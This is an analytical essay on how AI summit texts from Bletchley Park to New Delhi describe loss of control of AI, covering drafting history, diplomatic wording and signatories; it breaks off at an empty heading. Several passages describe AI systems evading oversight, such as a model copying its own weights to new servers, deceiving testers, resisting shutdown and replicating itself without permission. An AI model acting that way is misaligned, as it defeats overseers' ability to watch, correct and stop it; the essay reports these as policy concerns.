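# Loss-of-control language in AI summit declarations from Bletchley to Paris

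## The AI summits and how their texts are read

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments discuss artificial intelligence with researchers and the companies that build it. The first was held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and each summit has produced at least one joint text. In the texts from Bletchley Park and Seoul, governments wrote that people might fail to keep the most advanced AI under control. The Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration of 2026 contain no such passage. How much this difference matters depends partly on what kind of documents these are, and diplomats seldom explain the conventions they follow in writing them.

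### The four summits

- Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023. The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit. About 150 people came, among them heads of government, ministers and company leaders, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The main text is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published with the names of 28 countries and the European Union.
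- Seoul, 21–22 May 2024. South Korea and the United Kingdom chaired the AI Seoul Summit together. The programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has a leaders' session on the first day and a ministers' session on the second. Each session had its own text, and the Australian government reprinted both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024): the Seoul Declaration, with an annexed Statement of Intent on safety science, and the Seoul Ministerial Statement.
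- Paris, 10–11 February 2025. France and India chaired the AI Action Summit, with participants from over 100 countries and one day for heads of state and government. The main text is the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).
- New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026. India hosted the AI Impact Summit, which world leaders and AI companies attended. The main text is the AI Impact Summit Declaration, better known as the New Delhi Declaration, in the version that India's Ministry of External Affairs published.

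No organisation runs the series. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo published a week before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) called it an "improvised sequence" that depended heavily on each host. They noted that the early hosts knew a lot about advanced AI safety and that later ones might not, and they proposed a small permanent team to preserve some institutional memory between summits. Without such a team, a phrase stays in the next text only if the new host, or a government commenting on its draft, wants to keep it.

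### Declarations, statements and summaries

A leaders' declaration is issued in the name of heads of state or government. The Seoul declaration opens with "We, world leaders representing", and most of its nine short paragraphs are about general aims. A ministerial statement comes from the ministers responsible for the subject and tends to be longer and more technical. More countries can also join it. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU joined the ministers' statement, compared with ten countries and the EU for the leaders' declaration. Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi each had a single main text in the name of "countries" or "participants".

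The host writes a chair's summary in its own name to describe what people said. Nobody else signs it, so nobody else has to accept every word. This explains why the phrase "loss of control" appears in the UK government's summary of the first summit, among the harms that participants thought especially pressing, but not in the declaration, where the countries settled for "issues of control". The summary is the United Kingdom's account, not the agreed view of 28 countries. The same is true of the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement about a smaller session at Bletchley Park with ten countries, the EU and ten companies.

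The summit texts all state political intentions without creating legal duties, and officials are careful to keep them non-binding. Before anyone had endorsed the Paris statement, the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) classed it as a "non-binding instrument". The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in a few pages.

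Governments still argue over the wording because others can quote it back at them and build on it. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with influencing companies as well as states, because governments at Seoul got AI developers to promise to present risk-management frameworks in time for Paris. The developers made that promise at the same meeting, but in a separate document.

### How governments agree on a text

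The host's officials write a draft and send it to other governments for comment. They revise and recirculate it until no government the host wants as a signatory still objects. The countries do not vote. A government that cannot accept the final text can decline to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris.

The EU approved the final version of the Paris text before the summit opened, so discussions at the summit could not have changed what it approved. The member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate on 2 December 2024. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission then took drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, collected written comments, and submitted the final version on 4 February. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every delegation had voted in favour when the written procedure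 closed at 19:09 on 6 February, four days before the summit.

Almost all of the New Delhi declaration was also written before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft dated 10 February 2026, with the word "number" in brackets in place of the count of countries and the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsers' names. India published the same wording after the summit, apart from corrections of spelling and grammar.

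Drafting by consensus favours phrases that each government can read in its own way. It also makes omissions hard to interpret. When a passage is missing from a final text, one or many governments may have struck it out, or the host may never have included it. The only way to find out is from the drafts or the people who were in the room.

Agreed language is wording that governments have already accepted in one text and can reuse in another without negotiating it again. One example is "safe, secure and trustworthy". The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution with those words in its title shortly before the Seoul summit. The leaders at Seoul welcomed the resolution and used the phrase, and it appeared again in Paris. Because agreed language is easy to reuse, its absence from a text is better evidence of a choice than the absence of a phrase that governments had never accepted.

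Summit wording is settled only among the countries that agreed to it. China joined the Bletchley Declaration but is on neither list of countries that backed the Seoul texts. It had therefore not accepted what the ministers in Seoul said about AI systems evading human oversight, and a later host who wanted China to sign could not treat that language as settled.

### The scale of verbs

The main verb of a sentence in a diplomatic text shows how far the signatories are willing to go. Here is one invented sentence, about testing AI models before release, at five strengths:

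- "We note proposals to test advanced AI models before release." The signatories admit that the proposals exist. They may think them foolish.
- "We recognise the importance of testing advanced AI models before release." They accept that testing matters, without a word on who should do it.
- "We affirm that developers should test advanced AI models before release." This is now their own position, and critics can hold them to it.
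- "We resolve to work together on testing advanced AI models before release." They intend to act, though they could satisfy this with a few meetings.
- "We commit to testing every advanced AI model before its release in our countries." An outsider could check whether they did.

Diplomats rank these verbs by habit rather than by rule, and "affirm" is only slightly stronger than "recognise". A qualifying phrase can also undo the force of a strong verb. In the Bletchley Declaration, the countries resolve to identify and understand the risks of the most advanced AI and "as appropriate act" on them, which leaves each government to decide what is appropriate.

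The object of the verb matters at least as much as the verb itself. In New Delhi the participants "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", a commitment that seems hard to break. The ministers in Seoul used "committed" four times, always under the headings of innovation and inclusivity. Under safety they preferred "recognize", "affirm" and "plan".

### Loss of control, alignment and human oversight

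The participants at Bletchley Park backed a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Its 2025 edition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose systems end up beyond anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses nearly the same definition.

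Both parts of the definition must be met. If a system misbehaves and engineers switch it off that afternoon, nobody has lost control in this sense. The 2026 edition of the safety report made the definition slightly stricter by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that version because it keeps attention on catastrophic cases.

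Others define loss of control differently. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be temporary. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared many definitions and found no consensus, even on whether control can be regained. They proposed degrees of loss of control, from a "deviation" that is easy to contain, through damage that people can contain with great difficulty, to human extinction. Two governments can therefore sign the same sentence about "control" with quite different events in mind.

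People can also lose control of AI by ceding it, without any system resisting them. This is called passive loss of control. Following the safety report, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains that competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions to AI systems, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. For example, every bank in a country could hand its lending decisions to AI because its rivals had done so, and ten years later nobody at any bank could explain or safely reverse them.

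In active loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, for example by hiding what they are doing or copying themselves somewhere out of reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which researchers presented code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when given the opportunity. A person could instruct a system to behave like this, but the more common worry is that a system would do it when nobody wanted it to.

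That worry is about alignment, or whether an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. A misaligned system tends to do something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this happens. Developers may give a system a goal that only roughly matches what they want, or the system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

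Misalignment of that sort is common and mostly harmless. It could lead to loss of control only if the system were also able to undermine control and were deployed with the access and permissions to do so.

Human oversight is people's ability to watch, correct and stop an AI system. The phrase is ambiguous in summit texts because it also has a much older, more routine use, such as for a clerk reviewing a computer's decision on a benefits claim. In the Bletchley Declaration, "appropriate human oversight" appears in a list with fairness, ethics and privacy. A sentence that supports human oversight therefore does not necessarily refer to the risk of losing it.

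### Five questions for a summit text

1. Did the signatories name the hazard? They need not have written "loss of control". Loss-of-control language is any passage that names the hazard, its causes or its signs, so a reference to AI that evades oversight qualifies. A wish for "trustworthy" AI does not, since it would fit a text about biased hiring software equally well.

2. Did they explain how it could arise? Misalignment, deception and self-copying are things that researchers can test for. Excessive delegation calls for different remedies, and "risks" on its own calls for none in particular.

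3. How grave did they call it? Here it pays to check what the adjective belongs to. A sentence about "catastrophic" harm may cover terrorists who misuse AI and systems that escape control, without any claim about which is worse.

4. What did they undertake to do? The verb comes first, then the object, any softener, and whether there is a date or a named body that has to deliver.

5. Who signed? The totals are shakier than they look. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late. The Élysée's list for Paris has Estonia twice, omits Cambodia and includes the company Hugging Face, while the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. For New Delhi, Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and international organisations, the Global Government Forum's *Declaration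 on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) had 89 countries and the EU, and India's Ministry of External Affairs lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

Whether the United States and China joined a text matters more than how many countries did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers in the United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024, and developers in China produced 24.2%. Both countries joined the Bletchley Declaration, but only the United States joined the Seoul texts and only China joined the Paris statement. Both joined again at New Delhi.

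## The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023

The Bletchley Declaration has ten paragraphs and mentions the hazard of losing control of AI in two sentences. The countries wrote "issues of control" both times, although British officials had been calling the hazard "loss of control" for more than a month before the summit.

### The two sentences

The Bletchley Declaration states that "substantial risks may arise" from "potential intentional misuse" of frontier AI or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

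The word "unintended" separates issues of control from misuse, in which someone intends the result, such as using a model to design a pathogen. A week before the summit, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gave two reasons why an AI system might try to reduce human control: a bad actor could instruct it to, or it could have goals that nobody meant to give it. Under the Declaration's wording, the first case is misuse and only the second is an issue of control.

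"Issues" of control is much milder than "loss" of control. "Loss" means that control is already gone and, on the usual definition, that there is no clear way to regain it. "Issues" could include anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system that nobody can shut down. "Relating to" is just as loose, since the countries connected these issues to misalignment without saying that misalignment causes them.

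"Alignment" is broad too. The discussion paper notes that discrimination by a biased model can count as an alignment problem, because the developers did not intend it. A government could therefore have accepted the whole phrase while thinking mainly of unfair hiring software. There is a case for this breadth. Stuart Armstrong, of the company Aligned AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration* that the short-term harms are a preview of the long-term risks, because in both cases an AI system does something its users did not want. But a phrase that covers both does not indicate how severe the harm could be.

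The countries said the issues arise "in part" because the capabilities of frontier models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". Research could address that cause, and most of what the countries undertook to do was research. The discussion paper also gave other causes. Companies and states have economic and geopolitical reasons to hand decisions over to AI, and the more an economy depends on AI systems, the more it costs to put people back in charge. Better science would not remove those incentives. The words "in part" allow for them, but the countries did not mention them.

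The Declaration uses a weaker name for the hazard than the British paper but makes a firmer claim about it. The British paper attributed the worry about AI systems seeking influence to "some experts" and called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". In the Declaration, the countries stated in their own name that substantial risks may arise, and they did not mention experts or disputes.

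The other sentence comes three paragraphs later and is about what developers should do. The countries "encourage" developers and others involved to be open and answerable, in whatever way suits the context, about how they plan to track and reduce harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". The phrase "issues of control" appears here without "unintended" or any reference to alignment, so its meaning depends on the earlier sentence. This is the only place where the countries connect the hazard with anybody preventing it, but a company could satisfy the request by publishing a plan, whether or not the plan was any good.

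According to the UK government's summary of the summit, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published safety policies on 27 October, five days before the countries issued the Declaration. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) explains that British officials had asked frontier developers for such policies. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI risk at Cambridge, welcomed the countries' call for openness but added that the programme's own analysis had found the companies' policies short on key detail.

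### Catastrophic harm, and who has to do what

Shortly after the first sentence about control, the countries wrote that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and attributed this potential to the most significant capabilities of frontier models.

The declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm very probably covers loss of control. "Deliberate or unintentional" repeats the earlier pairing of "intentional misuse" with "unintended issues of control", so the natural reading is that either could end in catastrophe. However, a reluctant government could take "unintentional" to mean only accidents in cybersecurity and biotechnology, where the countries had just declared themselves "especially concerned" about risks. Such accidents can happen without any AI system escaping control. For example, a laboratory worker might follow a model's bad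 advice and release a pathogen by mistake. The countries also did not say whether misuse or loss of control was more likely to cause a catastrophe.

As for obligations, the strongest verb in the Declaration is "resolve", which the countries used four times. They resolved to:

- work together on safe and trustworthy AI
- intensify their cooperation on frontier risks
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
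- keep up a global dialogue and continue the research.

They never used "commit", although the British note on New Zealand's late arrival refers to "the commitment to the Bletchley Declaration".

None of the four resolutions mentions control, which they cover only as one of the frontier risks that the countries would study and, "as appropriate", act on. The countries also affirmed that understanding these risks better was "especially urgent" and that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems. Robert Trager, director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the Science Media Centre that this amounted to more voluntary regulation, which was "very likely to be insufficient". Trager took the verb "encourage" as confirmation, and thought the countries had fallen somewhat behind the United States, where a new executive order put binding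 requirements on developers.

### From "loss of control" to "issues of control"

The pairing of misuse with loss of control came from the summit's host, the UK government. Its scope note *AI Safety Summit* (2023), first published on 25 September, named "misuse risks" and "loss of control risks" as the two categories for the summit to focus on. The note linked loss of control to advanced systems that ought to act in line with "our values and intentions". It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international bodies and national governments. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Matt Clifford, one of two officials who represented the prime minister in preparing the summit, likewise named misuse and loss of control as the biggest potential risks for the global community.

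British officials then circulated a draft declaration dated 16 October. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted several passages. The draft already contained the phrase "issues of control", but with the explanation "where AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". Other news outlets highlighted the same words, and The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) put them near the top.

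The explanation matches the discussion paper almost word for word. Besides the gradual handover of decisions to AI, the paper describes systems that "actively seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The UK government published it on 25 October, nine days after the date on the draft, so the two were probably prepared at the same time. Officially, the paper was a basis for discussion prepared by UK government staff and did not represent policy, but its language got into a draft that Britain was asking other countries to adopt.

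By 1 November the explanation had gone. Here are the passages that can be compared:

| Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
| "issues of control, where AI systems may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
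| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| "AI must be designed" | "AI should be designed" |

Nearly all of these edits made the text milder, though changing the harm from "significant" to "serious" made it slightly stronger. The word "dangerous" occurs four times in the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted and nowhere in the Declaration. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still has "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities" where the countries had agreed on "potentially harmful". The press office may have been working from an older version.

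The edit softened the control sentence and also changed its meaning. The draft described AI systems that want something and act to get it. In the final text, only people have intentions, and the problem is that a system fails to match them. A government that found the idea of power-seeking machines absurd could accept this. The new wording is also broader, because "unintended issues of control" can include people gradually handing over too much control, while the draft described only active loss of control.

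The Declaration also dropped the word "values", referring only to "human intent" where the scope note had referred to "our values and intentions". "Our values" would have been an awkward phrase for Washington and Beijing to share. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attended the leaders' closed session on the second day. His article *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) lists among the hardest questions how to build human values into AI when people and cultures disagree so much about their ideals. Intent avoids some of this difficulty, because people can agree that a system should do what its operators want without agreeing on what those operators should want.

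It is not known who asked for the changes. Officials aimed to settle the wording by 25 October, and a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Britain was close to a final version, so the decisive edits probably came within about ten days of the draft. Britain is an unlikely source. On 26 October the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* still described loss of control as a case where systems "may act autonomously" against "our intentions or values". After the summit, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* reported some experts' concern that humanity "could lose control of advanced systems", perhaps permanently. The EU is not an obvious source either. According to Milligan and Deutsch, it wanted the agreed approach to fit its AI legislation, including a focus on the loss of control of advanced systems. The remaining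 candidates are 27 countries, some of them EU members with their own views.

The compromise lasted. The declaration's phrase about alignment with human intent later entered EU law almost unchanged, and ministers at Seoul described the same hazard more fully.

### The roundtable on loss of control

On 1 November, the day the countries issued the Declaration, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired a roundtable titled "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI", one of eight at the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the discussion in six points, which Britain published as chair of the summit and "not as a UK government policy document".

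Participants considered the systems of the day, the GPT-4 generation, fairly easy to control because they needed people to prompt them, usually failed at long-term plans and could do little in the physical world. They expected future models to improve in all these respects. They thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human oversight, but they found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose "an existential threat" if it were misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled.

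The participants' account is much plainer and more careful than the Declaration. They separated current models from future ones, said what they did not know, and named the worst case, which the countries described only as "catastrophic".

The participants were also more willing to discuss remedies. They suggested that greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, "or potentially even a pause", might be suitable, but added that this would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from getting around it. The Declaration does not mention a pause. Marc de Kamps, a computer scientist at the University of Leeds, told the Science Media Centre that a moratorium on risky AI would be impossible to enforce because experts would never agree on where useful technology ends and risky technology begins.

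Participants in Teo's session also agreed that people should not hand some decisions to an AI system. The session's summary mentions "working through" how society can avoid relying on AI too much, but nobody undertook to write a list of such decisions. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, overstates the outcome when it reports that the delegates "resolved to define" a set of them.

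Other sessions touched on control. Scientists in one roundtable called for "non-removable off switches", and the UK government's summary of the whole summit records a suggestion that AI in critical infrastructure should have "an infallible off-switch". Cuéllar recalled a well-regarded private-sector delegate suggesting that between 2025 and 2030, emerging systems could pose a risk of rogue behaviour that would be hard to control.

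None of this could have had much effect on the Declaration, because officials had planned to finish the text a week earlier. The difference between the two documents also does not prove that governments rejected the plainer language. A minister can chair a discussion of existential threats without wanting the phrase in a declaration that carries the country's name. The roundtables also included company executives and academics, who did not need a foreign ministry to approve their words.

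### Who joined, and how China came to agree

Twenty-eight countries and the EU joined the Declaration:

- Europe: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, as well as the EU.
- The Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States.
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea.
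- The Middle East and Africa: Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The official text lists "the countries represented", which the British press release describes as endorsing the Declaration. According to CSIS's debrief, nine of these countries, including China, were outside the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, the groups of mostly richer countries that had led earlier work on AI. South Korea, France and India, which hosted the next three summits, all joined the Declaration, so each had accepted its sentence about "issues of control" before drafting a text of its own.

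*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes the Declaration as the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China. Little is publicly known about how Britain secured China's agreement. Horsfall notes in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that Britain invited China despite objections. China sent Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology, who told the summit that Beijing was ready to collaborate more and help build an international "governance framework" (South China Morning Post, *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety*, 2023). Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI.

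Britain made it easier for China to agree by keeping the Declaration separate from the more sensitive business of the summit. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries (Meyer, 2023, *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*). China did not join the second day's statement on safety testing, although Cuéllar wrote that it did. The Declaration required little of China. The countries twice allowed for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also resolved to work through existing international forums and welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity. Any of these passages might have been included for China's sake, but India, Brazil or Kenya could have wanted them just as much.

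There is no good evidence that the control sentence was softened for China. Meyer, citing the Financial Times, noted that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than the Declaration's against AI's "existential risk to humanity", but added that this was not the official Chinese position. ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview with the British organiser, advertises "surprising commonalities" in how China saw AI safety. China may have found the subject of control less objectionable than outsiders expected.

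### What people made of it in 2023

Many of those who noticed that the declaration did not mention existential risk welcomed the omission. Aldo Faisal, a professor of AI and neuroscience at Imperial College London, told the Science Media Centre that the focus had moved away from "science fiction inspired existential risks" towards practical regulation. Rashik Parmar, then head of BCS, the British professional body for IT, considered the attention to disinformation more pressing than "speculation about existential risk". The Chinese academics who had signed the stricter statement saw the omission as a weakness.

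They all correctly noted that the declaration does not use the words "existential", "extinction" or "takeover", but Faisal overstated the shift. The countries wrote that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm without anyone intending it, and that problems with controlling it were one of the two main sources of risk. Both people who believed in an AI takeover and people who thought the idea was silly could sign this, which is presumably why so many governments did.

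Others thought the countries had given distant risks too much room. Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, thought the Declaration was "more focused" on the possible creation of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), and argued that deepfakes in elections and biased data were more urgent. Kamala Harris, the US vice president, made a similar point at the American embassy on the first day of the summit. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, Harris asked, "is that not existential for him?" CSIS's debrief describes Harris's point as the diplomatic version of what many civil society groups were saying. Most of those groups in London for the summit were not invited to Bletchley Park, so they met at the British Library.

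Cohn's description does not fit the text well. The declaration does not mention artificial general intelligence. The countries defined frontier AI by reference to "today's most advanced models", and they were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, where AI was already causing problems. Before discussing frontier AI, they listed human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and other matters, and called all of them "critically important".

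Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, made a better version of the complaint, objecting to the emphasis on frontier models when other powerful AI systems had been doing documented harm for years. Six of the Declaration's ten paragraphs refer to the frontier, as do its agenda and its research network. On everyday harms, the countries affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them" and welcomed the work of other international bodies, which offered little to people already being harmed. On loss of control, the Declaration offered a research programme and a phrase that depended on the unsettled term "alignment". Ó hÉigeartaigh remarked that day that key aspects of alignment "remain under-defined".

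## The Seoul summit texts of May 2024

Governments agreed on three texts at the AI Seoul Summit. The leaders' Seoul Declaration and its annexed Statement of Intent contain no loss-of-control language. The third text, which ministers issued a day later, describes loss of control more fully than any other summit text from Bletchley to Paris.

### What the leaders left out

The leaders met by video link on 21 May 2024. Their Declaration was issued in the name of the EU and ten countries: the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. According to the text the Australian government reprinted, the leaders recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, supported the creation of AI safety institutes, and wanted to address a "broad range of risks". The Declaration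 gives no example of such a risk and does not contain the words "control", "oversight" or "misuse".

The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), describes how the new safety institutes would work together. They might share information about models, monitor harms and safety incidents, and build tests jointly, with the "shared ambition" of forming an international network. Some of those tests would presumably look for signs that a system could escape control, but the leaders did not specify what to test for. The annex uses the verb "align" only to describe the governments' own policies.

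The omission is weak evidence of any objection, because all ten countries and the EU joined the ministers' statement the next day, with its much stronger language. Officials may have left the detail to the ministers. But the leaders mentioned gender diversity and the environmental footprint of AI, so they could also have included a clause about losing control of AI. Evidently nobody thought it essential for presidents and prime ministers to endorse one.

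### Paragraph 1.4, clause by clause

The safety section of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) opens, in paragraph 1.1, with the claim that it is "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", from both existing and future systems. The same paragraph uses "meaningful human oversight" in its routine sense, listing it among the principles of AI safety alongside privacy and data protection.

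The ministers first referred to "severe risks" in paragraph 1.2. Paragraph 1.3 gives the first example, a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons. In paragraph 1.4, the ministers recognised that "such severe risks" could also come from a model or system's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight".

A system evades oversight when it escapes people's notice or stops them from correcting it or switching it off. Such evasion is not necessarily loss of control, but it is a cause or a sign of it. People can also observe evasion, unlike "issues of control". For example, researchers can give a system the chance to disable its own monitoring and count how often it does so.

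Being capable of something is different from having a propensity to do it, just as a locksmith may be able to burgle houses but have no inclination to. To test an AI system's capability for concealment, an evaluator would tell it to hide what it was doing and see whether it succeeded. To test its propensity, the evaluator would give it a task in which hiding something was useful and see whether it did so unprompted.

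The ministers mentioned only capability when they discussed weapons. A terrorist could use a capable model to attack a city even if the model had no inclination to do so. By adding "propensity" in paragraph 1.4, the ministers accepted that the danger could also come from how a system tends to behave when nobody has asked it to do harm. The countries at Bletchley Park had attributed the problem to capabilities that people did not fully understand.

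On the same day, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that countries had recognised the risk from a "potential frontier AI capability" to evade oversight, but it did not mention propensity. The plan to define severe risks, later in the ministers' statement, also refers only to capabilities.

Next come the ways in which a system might evade oversight. The word "including" introduces them, so the ministers did not mean the list to be complete:

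- "Safeguard circumvention" is getting around the limits that people have placed on a system. For example, a system without internet access might find a connection that its operators forgot to block.
- "Manipulation and deception" would include a system that behaves well only when it detects a test, or one that talks an operator out of switching it off.
- "Autonomous replication and adaptation" means that a system copies itself to other computers and changes itself as needed to keep running, without anyone's help.

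The ministers were concerned with replication and adaptation "conducted without explicit human approval or permission". This wording excludes cases where an engineer tells a system to install copies of itself on a company's servers. Read literally, it also excludes cases where a criminal orders a system to spread across the internet, which would be misuse, because a human has approved the action. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* gave the clause a much wider meaning, reporting that the ministers had highlighted systems that "act otherwise autonomously" without approval. That reading would classify even routine actions as severe risks, such as an office assistant ordering printer paper without asking.

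In the second sentence of the paragraph, the ministers "note the importance" of gathering more data on the risks from systems with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves, choosing the steps and using other software. Participants in the Bletchley Park roundtable on loss of control had thought the models of 2023 fairly easy to control because they were bad at such tasks.

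The ministers use "note", about the weakest verb available, but in the same sentence they "acknowledge the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of these systems. They accept that prevention cannot wait for more research, which governments often call for when they want to put off a decision. They pair a mild verb, "acknowledge", with a strong object, "necessity", and give no date.

The Seoul text also left "misalignment" undefined, so readers have to guess whether a misaligned system is one that acts against the wishes of its developer, its user or society at large. The Bletchley phrase was vague about almost everything else, but it did specify alignment with "human intent".

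The only safeguard the ministers named against these risks is "the capacity for meaningful human oversight". Relying on oversight to contain a system defined by evading it is somewhat circular, because adding more overseers will not stop a system that deceives them. The word "capacity" allows a better reading, that developers should make sure people can inspect and stop their systems before anyone has to rely on oversight. The ministers did not suggest what anyone should do if developers could not manage this. The UK government reported that countries had "committed to working with companies" on safeguards, which is firmer than the ministers' text, where such work is only mentioned as one way of meeting a need.

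### What was new since Bletchley

Compared with the Bletchley Declaration, the ministers' statement is more specific on nearly every point except the worst outcome:

| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the hazard | "unintended issues of control" | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" |
| How it could arise | "relating to alignment with human intent" | circumventing safeguards, manipulation and deception, self-copying; "misalignment" |
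| Gravity | "substantial risks"; "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks", the same term as for chemical and biological weapons |
| Main verbs | "encourage", "resolve" | "recognize", "note", "acknowledge" |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU |

The British draft of October 2023 described AI systems that might "seek to increase their own influence", but the final Bletchley text left this out. Six months later, most of the same countries accepted a description of systems that deceive people and copy themselves without permission. This is active loss of control, and in some ways it is more alarming than the language they had removed. It may have been easier to accept because the ministers described only behaviour, not what an AI system might want. A government can agree that a model might copy itself even if it finds the idea of a model having motives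 absurd.

The statement is also narrower than the Bletchley Declaration in that paragraph 1.4 does not cover passive loss of control, in which people cede control without any system evading them. The Bletchley phrase left room for this. The principle of meaningful human oversight in paragraph 1.1 of the statement has some bearing on it.

It is not known who drafted the paragraph, but Britain is the most likely source. It chaired the summit with South Korea and had pressed for such language before Bletchley, and its press release mentioned evading oversight in the second sentence of its main text. The list of behaviours was also circulating among scientists. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines for AI: autonomous replication, power seeking, assisting weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. *AI Safety in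 China* (2025), a review by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the agreement. The ministers' statement includes replication, deception and help with weapons as severe risks, but not power seeking or cyberattacks.

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, cited the Beijing red lines in a speech to the ministers' session. Tse wanted governments to agree on red lines of their own, test continually for early signs that a model was approaching one, and prepare responses for when it did, such as requiring human oversight until developers had proved the system safe. The speech came too late to affect the wording of the summit agreements, which were "largely set in stone before delegates even arrived", according to the Guardian's *What we learned from the global AI summit in South Korea* (2024).

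### How severe, and how certain

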